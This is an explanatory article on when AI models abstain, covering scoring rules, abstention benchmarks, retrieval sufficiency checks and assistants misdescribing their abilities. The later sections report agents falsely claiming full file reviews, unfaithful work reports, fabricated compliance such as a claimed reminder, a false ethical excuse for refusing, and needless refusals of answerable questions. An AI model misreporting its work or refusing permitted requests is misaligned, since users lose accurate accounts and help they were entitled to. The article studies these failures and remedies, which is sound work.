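That is a large reduction in errors for a small loss, but it isn't quite as good as it sounds. From those figures, the cautious model can have solved at most about 18% of the problems. If each wrong answer lost 4 points, 18 right and 9 wrong out of every 100 would give a negative score, and a model that abstained on everything would do better. The formula may be part of the reason. On a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right, the formula is highest when the model tries about 29% of the time, whereas under the threshold rule it would always abstain. Keeping training from collapsing seems to mean accepting some guessing.

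The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which is mostly not maths, the F1 score rose from 47 with a fairly optimistic sentence to 68 with the most cautious one. Qwen's ordinary assistant model of the same size scored 59. In Minesweeper, where a player can stop before hitting a mine, another model trained to value stopping won more games (77% versus 67%) and hit a mine in fewer (6% versus 17%). Arora and colleagues suspect that caution kept the model in winnable positions.

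Tsvilodub and colleagues reward models for ending their reasoning soon after they determine whether any information is missing. Across several small models, this raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, with no real loss on answerable questions. But the training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the gain could be smaller with real users.

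All of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most used far smaller ones. The large developers have probably tried something similar, but they publish few details of how they train models to abstain. Most of the evidence about their models comes from test results.

### How current models score

The best-known test that penalises wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each has one short answer, and the model has no web search. Its instructions are to answer only if confident. The score is

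100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This sets *c* at 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Partly right answers and abstentions score zero.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 at its high setting answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, 39% against 36%. But it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about half of the whole test.

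Scores have risen quickly since. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. In September, it listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. It then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 around the start of November, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

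Much of the improvement comes from greater knowledge, since the highest share of correct answers rose from 39% to 68% over the year. The leading models differ considerably in how they handle the remaining questions. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how two of them divide up the questions.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
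| Abstained or partly right | about 10% | about 37% |
| Score if *c* = 0 | 68 | about 59 |
| Score if *c* = 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score if *c* = 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, so it is the better source for someone who checks every answer. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about half the credit for a right one, and it scores much higher at a penalty of 3. The last row is slightly unfair to Claude because the instructions didn't mention a penalty of 3, and a model told about it might have abstained more.

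Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get fully right. This figure can mislead on its own. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can't know much and must abstain on nearly everything it doesn't know. Conversely, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking after its release although it came 15th at avoiding wrong answers.

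Developers' reports don't show steady progress towards abstaining more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. On factual questions asked without web search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was lower by less than the margin of error. The two models therefore look about equal on that score, even though the newer one gives users more false answers.

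Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so the scores don't measure how models handle questions with false premises or missing details. AbstentionBench is still the main public evidence on those questions, but none of the AbstentionBench results above cover a leading model from late 2026.

### The price in unneeded refusals

The obvious objection is that an assistant that abstains more will turn away more people it could have helped. In the council example, the assistant abstains on 400 questions under the strictest policy, and it would have got 220 of them right, so more than half of its abstentions are unnecessary. This is unavoidable with a given estimate of confidence, because a higher threshold removes right answers along with wrong ones.

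A better estimate reduces the number of right answers lost. If the assistant could identify exactly the 210 questions it would get wrong, it could abstain on those and keep all 790 right answers. Real estimates are far less accurate, but the 2026 training results suggest that many models could abstain more often without losing many right answers. Arora and colleagues' model cut errors by 70 percentage points and lost about 3 points of right answers, and in AbstentionBench most models seldom abstained on questions they should have answered.

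That last finding needs care because nearly half of the test questions in such studies are unanswerable. After ordinary maths training, Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model abstained on 45% of the unanswerable questions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, and 93% of its abstentions were justified. Those figures imply that it wrongly abstained on about 3% of the answerable questions. If only 5% of the questions put to a real assistant were unanswerable, these rates would make more than half of its abstentions wrong, by the same arithmetic as for scope filters.

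The threshold rule itself can take account of the objection. So far abstaining has cost nothing, but a person who gets no answer has lost time and may give up. If abstaining costs *d* points, the assistant should answer when

*p* > (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*)

With *c* at 3 and *d* at half a point, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. The assistant should then answer the questions in the middle band after all, since doing so scores 355 points, against 280 for abstaining. The size of *d* depends a lot on what the person can do next. A resident loses a few minutes if they can ring the council in office hours, but much more if they ask at midnight about a deadline at nine the next morning.

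## Checking whether the sources contain the answer

Confidence thresholds deal with what a model remembers from training. An assistant that answers from documents also needs to check whether the documents it finds contain the answer.

Suppose an advice charity runs an assistant that answers questions from the charity's guidance pages. A mother in Glasgow asks whether her eight-year-old can get free school lunches. In Scotland, every child in the first five years of primary school can get them. In England, an eight-year-old's eligibility generally depends on which benefits the family receives. The charity's pages give only the English rule.

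Before anyone asks anything, software cuts the pages into passages a few paragraphs long and computes an embedding for each. When the mother asks her question, the software computes an embedding for the question too and picks the passages closest in meaning, often five. Some systems also match keywords. The model then receives the passages, the question and the operator's instructions, and writes a reply.

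The search returns the English pages because they are the closest match in the collection. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a web cache reports a miss when a page is absent, but this kind of search always returns its top passages.

### Where the gap disappears

| Where things go wrong | What happens to the Glasgow question | What would put it right |
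|---|---|---|
| The collection | No page covers Scotland | Someone adds the page |
| The search | A Scottish page exists, but the search doesn't return it | A better search, or a reworded question |
| The passages | They give the English rule and mention only that Scotland differs | A check on whether the passages are sufficient |
| The model | It applies the English rule to Glasgow, or recalls a Scottish rule that may be out of date | An instruction to stay within the passages, or a check on the reply |

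All four can lead to the same confident paragraph, so the charity can't tell from the reply whether it needs to write a page or fix its search.

A search can easily miss a page that exists. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used a wiki about the video game Minecraft. When the wiki contained the answer, the five retrieved passages failed to include it 9% of the time. Many systems re-sort the results with a second, more careful model, but *From Topical Relevance to Answerability* (2026) notes that this model can't recover a passage that the first search missed. Similar documents, such as the charity's English and Scottish pages, are especially hard to tell apart. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) found that searches over tables usually reached the right group of tables, but often did little better than chance at picking the one with the answer.

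### What counts as sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a question has sufficient context if the retrieved text supports at least one plausible answer to it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a text that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

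Software can apply this definition to live questions because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But text that gives a wrong answer still counts as sufficient, so the check can't detect errors in the sources.

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on questions from three collections. Retrieval made the models more accurate overall but less likely to abstain. With retrieved documents, the share of questions on which a model abstained fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the models often gave a wrong answer, although Claude abstained more than the other two.

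The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training or could fill a gap in the text, and sometimes the question allowed only yes or no. The Glasgow question is also yes-or-no, so an assistant without the Scottish rule could pass a spot check by luck.

### Turning answerable questions into unanswerable ones

When a model fails on an unanswerable question, it may have failed to notice that the question was unanswerable, or it may have found the subject hard. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, separated these causes by starting with 200 questions that leading models had already answered correctly. They then used language models to introduce flaws into the question or its passages, following 176 sets of written instructions. For example, a language model might remove a chief executive's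 name, make a passage give two different revenue figures, or change the question to ask about a division that the company doesn't have.

The recipes cover six kinds of defect at three strengths. A competent model should still answer at the lowest strength, but decline and give the right reason at the other two. An altered case was included in the test only if every checker model approved it. A human expert reviewed 180 cases from each of the test's two parts and accepted 93% from one part and 88% from the other.

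With a single source passage, Claude 4 Sonnet did best of more than 30 models, declining for the right reason 73% of the time. With several documents, it did so 36% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47%. A refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure, so these scores understate how often the models noticed that something was wrong. GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4% of the single-passage cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Giving Claude more room to reason improved its score by less than one percentage point.

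The models recognised missing information more easily than other defects, and they often reported those other defects as missing information. This could mislead a user. If two of the charity's pages contradict each other and the assistant reports that the information is missing, the mother will look for another page instead of asking which of the two is current.

Models almost never recognised a mismatch in the level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the passage gives two people's salaries. *CLADE* (2026) describes a related failure in biomedical questions, in which the model guesses a specific answer when the passage names only the broad family it belongs to. No model found the exact answer from such passages in ordinary text. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that real documents are messier than deliberately damaged ones, so these failure rates may not apply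 to a working assistant.

### Searching again

An assistant can search again when the passages it has found are not enough to answer a question. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search. Half of the 1,188 questions had answers. The rest asked about something unknown, contained a false premise or left out a necessary detail.

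With search, correct answers to the answerable questions rose from 56% to 69% on average, while abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. Abstention in the other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average. The gain from search is therefore much better established than the harm, at least for the first few searches. When the researchers let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, but its abstention rate kept falling.

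Thakur and colleagues found that a single search had the opposite effect. Across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, it raised the share of gaps that models admitted from 17% to 56%. The kind of question probably explains the difference. Thakur and colleagues' unanswerable questions were about items added to Minecraft after the wiki pages in the collection were written. For a question about how much protection copper horse armour gives, the retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, which made the omission of copper easier to notice. Many of Xie and colleagues' questions were themselves faulty, such as how many eggs tigers lay. A model can notice such a fault without searching, and a search may only supply material for a bad answer.

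The two studies agree about repeated searching. When Thakur and colleagues let models search up to two more times, the rate at which they admitted gaps fell from 56% to 46%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

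Search results also affect whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues' models abstained at least 89% of the time when all the evidence they retrieved indicated that a question had no answer, and at most 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions, since people seldom publish pages about what is unknown. Adding ten such documents per question to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked them too low.

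A charity could do better by adding a page where it says its school-lunch guidance covers only England and links to the Scottish government's page. If the charity writes its page in the words parents use, the search should rank it highly, though nobody has tested this.

### Keeping the model to its passages

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer only from the reference material and to say when the material doesn't cover something. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, using three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration and university admissions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding it as a single sentence cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

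The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. For example, the source material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but the reply said that 6.5 was required. When a stronger model judged the same replies, it found unsupported additions in 17% and 19% of the covered parts. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one author.

Other studies found such instructions much less effective. Chen and colleagues told 12 small models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused up to 30% of those with sufficient evidence. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B is also small. Chen and colleagues chose passages that looked as if they contained the answer, which probably made the gaps harder to see. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading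 Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reports that small models told to abstain did so reliably when evidence was missing, but answered 42% of questions when a passage had been altered to support a wrong answer. A check for conflicts reduced this to 13% but also discarded many correct answers.

When the search fails, an assistant that keeps to the retrieved passages may decline questions it could have answered from memory. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that declined to answer when a figure was missing from its retrieved abstracts, even though the same model without documents got some of those questions right. Declining is a drawback in a trivia game, but it may be right for a benefits adviser, because an answer from memory could be years out of date.

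### A separate check

Alternatively, another program can check whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question before the model writes anything. Chen and colleagues built one called RINSE, which looks for three problems: a part of the question that no passage covers, passages that are on topic but don't contain an answer, and facts from several passages that don't combine into an answer. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model asked directly. RINSE typically takes about 37 milliseconds.

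When the evidence was insufficient, the filter reduced the share of questions the 12 small models answered from 64% to 51%. When the evidence was sufficient, the share fell from 86% to 78%. If one question in ten lacked a source, the filter would prevent about 12 unsupported answers and block about 70 supported ones per 1,000 questions. That is a poor trade-off unless unsupported answers do serious harm or the assistant can use the filter's warning to search again.

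Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency check with the model's stated confidence, so the assistant could still answer when the passages were weak but the model was probably right. This raised the share of its answers that were correct by at most 2% to 10%, depending on the model. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a commercial product that includes a sufficiency check.

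A sufficiency check doesn't show whether the model used the passages. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing names. In one example, the question is which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the passage says only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The software makes three copies of the question and passage, each with a different invented name for Bale. If the answer comes from the passage, the model should give an equivalent answer for every copy. The model answered "winger" for only one copy, so the assistant abstained.

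On a set of unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds and a sufficiency check each made GPT-5.1 abstain about 70% of the time. On a set of mostly answerable questions, the sufficiency check made it abstain 50% of the time and Twin Worlds 0.5%. Nguyen and colleagues also report results on 200 hard, unanswerable questions that the sufficiency check had rated as answerable. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of these and the sufficiency check on 11%, but choosing the questions this way favoured Twin Worlds.

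The method requires the model to answer four times and works best when names are central to the question. It might not help in the Glasgow case. Changing the names would probably expose an answer based on a memorized Scottish rule. But if the model had applied the English rule to Glasgow, it could apply an invented country's rule to an invented town just as consistently. The new names would also remove the only clue to the mistake, that Glasgow isn't in England.

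### Quotations and citations

Some assistants must support their answers with exact quotations, which software can check against the source. This prevents invented quotations, but it doesn't suit answers that combine several passages. GopherCite, a 2022 model trained to quote its sources, gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of the questions in one collection. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that GopherCite's developers warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false, because the source may be wrong.

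A citation after each claim lets the model use its own words, but someone then has to check that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing research reports with links. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. That share fell as the models searched more. Sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims when it could make up to two tool calls, such as searches, and 17% when it could make up to 150.

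The method may exaggerate the problem somewhat because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counted uncertain cases as failures. Even so, cited pages were relevant but failed to support the claims often enough to matter.

An answer can be wrong even when the cited source supports it. Suppose the assistant tells the mother that free lunches depend on her benefits and links to the English page. The citation could pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' checks, because the link works, the page is about school lunches, and it contains that rule. But the rule doesn't apply to her child. A better check would compare the place, date and other conditions in the question with those on the page.

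### Reporting an unsuccessful search

When asked about copper horse armour, Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer and listed the four kinds of armour they did mention. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would give no protection, when it actually gives four points. Thakur and colleagues call the second reply a premise denial and don't count it as admitting a gap, because the model had no grounds for saying that the item didn't exist. When models had no documents, switching on extended reasoning made 8 of 13 admit gaps significantly less often, and they often denied the premise instead.

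An assistant could say that its search found no Scottish rule, that the collection contains none, or that Scottish children have no such entitlement. The search supports only the first statement. The second requires a reliable list of the collection's contents, since a search can miss a page. The third requires a source that says so, or a collection that is complete by design, such as a full register of licensed taxi drivers, which can show that someone has no licence. Advice pages aren't complete in this way, so a benefit they don't mention may still exist.

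A useful report would therefore give the collection searched, the date of its contents and the nearest thing found. In the mother's case, that is the charity's guidance, the month of its last update and a rule that covers only England. She could then see that the gap is about Scotland and look for a Scottish source. The report takes her a few seconds to read, and it will sometimes lead people to look elsewhere for an answer that was in the collection. If the charity keeps a record of these searches, its staff can check which pages exist but didn't appear, and which they still need to write.

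## Stating correctly what the assistant can do

The mother in Glasgow wanted information, which a page could have supplied. Someone who asks for a reminder needs the assistant to act, which requires a tool such as a link to a calendar. One user asked a free chatbot for a reminder to phone someone in two days. The chatbot had no calendar or any other way to remind anyone, but it replied that it had set a reminder for 2 p.m., a time the user hadn't mentioned.

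In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) use the term "fabricated compliance" for when an assistant claims to have done something it isn't equipped to do. They found an example in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

### Requests to an assistant without tools

The WildChat assistant ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could only read and write text. It couldn't open web pages, run code, make images, accept files or recall earlier sessions. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python for requests that assumed the assistant had an ability it lacked. They then read 754 conversations the models had flagged and confirmed that 450 contained such a request.

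| What the user wanted | Example | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have a web page read | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" | 221 | 25.3% |
| A calculation | "what is 9+10" | 85 | 25.9% |
| To have code run | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 | 35.7% |
| An image, plot or sound | "make an image of a horse with 3 heads" | 62 | 62.9% |

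Among the smaller groups, eight conversations assumed the assistant remembered an earlier session, and seven assumed it could access the user's device, as the reminder did. Of the 450 conversations, 30.7% contained an explicit refusal. Software counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so it will have missed some indirect ones.

The assistant responded in five ways, sometimes several in one conversation.

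| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Refuses | Asked to read a web page, it says that it can't browse the internet |
| Answers with a qualification | It writes a program to extract data from a page it hasn't seen, and warns that the details depend on how the page is built |
| Does a different task | Asked to draw a curve, it writes a program that would draw one |
| Fabricates compliance | It says that it has set the reminder |
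| Attempts the task without mentioning a limit | Asked for the Earth's effective temperature, it works through the sum and gives 0.6 kelvin, when the usual answer is about 255 |

The refusal rate for images is high partly because of how the researchers chose the conversations. They left out those in which a user asked for a picture but settled for a program that would draw it, which removed many exchanges that contained no refusal. But they applied the same rule to calculations, where the rate was only 25.9%, so the rule can't explain the whole difference. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a text-only assistant can pretend to have read a page more easily than it can pretend to have produced a picture. At least once, though, the assistant did give a link to a screenshot that didn't exist.

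The assistant sometimes gave the wrong reason for refusing a request. Once, when asked to collect data from a website, it said that doing so was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, but it actually couldn't do it because it had no internet access.

People also repeated some requests more than others. O'Brien and colleagues treated each internet address as one user, which is an approximation. Requests to read a web page came from 144 addresses, and 26 of those addresses (18%) sent such requests in more than one conversation. The 62 requests for images and other non-text output each came from a different address.

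One possible explanation is that someone who asks for a picture and gets none can see that the assistant doesn't make pictures, whereas a made-up summary of a web page gives no clear sign of failure. The other is that people whose requests visibly failed went to another service and so dropped out of the records, while those who got a plausible summary had a reason to come back. The records aren't enough to distinguish between the two.

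The counts also can't show what users believed. A person who types "run this code" may think the assistant can run code, may be testing it, or may have pasted in a homework question without reading it closely. About 27% of the conversations about images and other non-text output looked like pasted coursework. One user, playing a chess-like game, asked the assistant to call a random-number function, then questioned it about where the numbers came from until it said they were "purely hypothetical". O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe the 450 cases as potential misconceptions. The screening also missed an unknown number of others, so the counts are minimums.

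Many current assistants can browse, run code and make images, so some of these requests would now succeed, but assistants still differ in their tools. The problem also extends beyond programming. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a category for assistants that misrepresent their abilities, for example by promising to keep information private.

### Why a model misdescribes its abilities

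A model's statements about its own abilities can draw only on its training and the current prompt. Most of the training text predates the tools an operator later connects, and the chatbots it describes are probably older than the model.

The same model also runs in products with different tools. In 2023, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT subscribers switch on a feature that let GPT-4 run Python code, but GPT-4 in WildChat had no such feature. No fixed answer to "Can you run code?" would have been right in both products. O'Brien and colleagues attribute these abilities to the deployed assistant, not the model.

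Even when a tool is present, the surrounding software can cause a false report. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs in which commercial models never used a tool. In 462 of them, the model had written its request for the tool and its final answer in a single output. The software checked for a final answer first and stopped before running the tool, so the answer gave the result the model had predicted. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, requested tools in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with another interface.

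### Predicting success

An assistant with the right tool can still fail, and models are poor at predicting whether they will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do.

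In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure and could decline any job. The researchers chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them. The models' decisions made sense given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the jobs, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

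Models remain overconfident even when they can see the finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 harder programming tasks. After a model wrote a solution, a second copy inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
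| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so it got no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

Newer models have the same fault to varying degrees. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to estimate their success before they began work. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the estimates exceeded actual success by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

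An operator who wants an assistant to say how likely it is to succeed should supply success rates measured for each specific task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance on prediction tasks varied widely, even between tasks that used the same data.

### Reporting unfinished work

An agent is an assistant that carries out a long task in many steps, usually while nobody watches. People then rely on its final report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review sets of files and say how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

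| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those they misled the user by claiming a full review or not mentioning the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

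Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, much as benchmarks reward guesses. OpenAI gave this explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and began rewarding models for admitting that they could not complete an impossible task. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Nobody can tell whether the change helped without a version trained the old way for comparison.

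The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary programming work. It compares 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents did, and finds at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

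In the cases studied where a user objected and the agent conceded, most of the false claims overstated success, though the agent had often done some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Users typically needed three further messages to sort out such a problem, and sometimes many more.

Some of the newest models instead understate their progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents label each message to a simulated telephone customer with the stage the task had reached. Midway through a task, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label at most 12% of the time, usually naming a stage they had already passed. Not counting a formatting error, GPT-6 Astra was always right midway, but after the task was complete it was right only 48% of the time, and all its mistakes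 then understated its progress. Some of those mistakes may be due to the label's wording, since an agent that has handed a customer to a human might not call the problem "completed".

### Listing the connected tools

The first remedy is to have the software generate a list of the assistant's tools from the running system and insert it into the prompt. *A Tool-Augmented, GPT-4 Chatbot for Real-Time Repository Data Analysis* (Chowdhury and Khan, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses this method to answer questions about software projects. The chatbot correctly answered 65 of the 66 questions its tools could handle and declined all 14 that they couldn't. With only 14 questions of the second kind, its true failure rate on them could still be as high as about 19%. The chatbot also wasn't tested without the list, so we can't tell how much the list contributed.

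A useful list of what the assistant can do would also include common abilities it lacks. The council's assistant might be told that it can search the council's website but can't open other links, see a resident's account, set reminders or recall earlier conversations. If the search tool fails, the software should take search off the list of what the assistant can do.

Testers can then request tasks that need a missing tool. In such tests, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) fails a model that says the tool exists, invents a substitute or simply answers the question, because a proper answer would need the tool's result. By that rule, the reply about the Earth's temperature would fail even if the number were right.

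### Checking that the action happened

A list of available tools doesn't help when one of them fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 requests, such as one for an account balance, and made every tool call fail. When the tool returned an error, the model never misled the user. When the tool reported success but the value was blanked out, the model misled the user 45% of the time, usually by presenting unusable data as the answer. None of the nine agent-building toolkits the researchers inspected included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

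Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write a line before each answer stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Across all the kinds of failure, this cut misleading replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. Since every retrieval in the test failed, the result doesn't show how often the extra line would make an assistant reject good data. Operators could also have the software turn blank or damaged results into plain errors, which Sethi and colleagues expect to help but haven't tested.

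Unlike the status line, a receipt doesn't rely on the model to describe what happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the model only requests an action. Separate software performs it and records the tool, the time and a digital fingerprint of the input and output. The software signs this record with a key that the model can't access, so the model can't forge a receipt for an action that never happened. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) adds a check before the reply reaches the user. Any claim to have changed something must match a receipt from the current turn, including details such as the date. This check would have stopped the WildChat assistant from telling its user that the reminder was set.

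But a receipt shows only that a tool ran, not that it had the intended effect. In an example from MIRAGE-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to message two employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open a chat with Mark, but Mike's chat stayed on the screen and the agent sent Mark's password to Mike. The agent that sent its work to the wrong copy of the project would have had a valid receipt too. The software therefore needs to check the result, for example by reading the new calendar entry back and comparing its date and time with the request.

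Long reports contain too many claims for a single check of this kind. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra compares each claim with the record of the agent's work, using the types of false claim they had found as a guide. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. Some facts don't require a model. For example, software can count the files an agent opened and put the number at the top of the report.

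### Showing abilities outside the chat

Even a correct denial may not convince the user. When the WildChat assistant declined to decode some text, one user replied, "You are able to give the output just give it". The assistant then claimed it could run a simulation of the code in its own environment. Since the assistant made both true and false statements about its abilities in the same chat, the user had no good way to tell them apart.

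O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend showing an assistant's abilities outside the conversation, perhaps as icons or a standard specification sheet. They add that it may matter more to show which commonly assumed abilities are missing, because people tend to overestimate what automated assistants can do. If the display and the prompt draw on the same list of connected tools, both will change when the calendar link breaks.

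## Wording the reply when an answer is missing or doubtful

A row of icons can show that the council's assistant has no calendar, but the assistant has to explain in its reply why it didn't answer a question about an allotment key. When a check finds a gap, the assistant has five choices.

| Reply | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | The assistant found nothing, and a guess could do harm | The person learns neither the reason nor where to go next |
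| Answer in part | The sources cover some of the question | Nothing marks the missing part, so the rest looks complete |
| Answer with a stated doubt | The answer is probably right and easy to check | The person ignores the doubt, or sees it so often that it means nothing |
| Ask a clarifying question | One missing detail decides the answer | The assistant asks, then turns out to have no source anyway |
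| Pass the person on | Somebody else can answer | The link leads to a home page, or to an office that is shut |

A reply can combine these. The mother in Glasgow could get the English rule on school lunches, a note that the guidance doesn't cover Scotland, and a link to the Scottish government's page.

### Declining and passing people on

People dislike being refused an answer, even when the alternative is a wrong one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with replies that appeared to come from a live AI system. Half of the answers were deliberately false. Depending on the group, the system declined none, two or four of the questions. Some groups also got a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

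People were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A refusal without a reason scored about 1.2 for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a reason raised that to 1.9 when the system declined two questions, but only to 1.4 when it declined four, an increase small enough to be chance. Which of the two reasons people saw made no difference.

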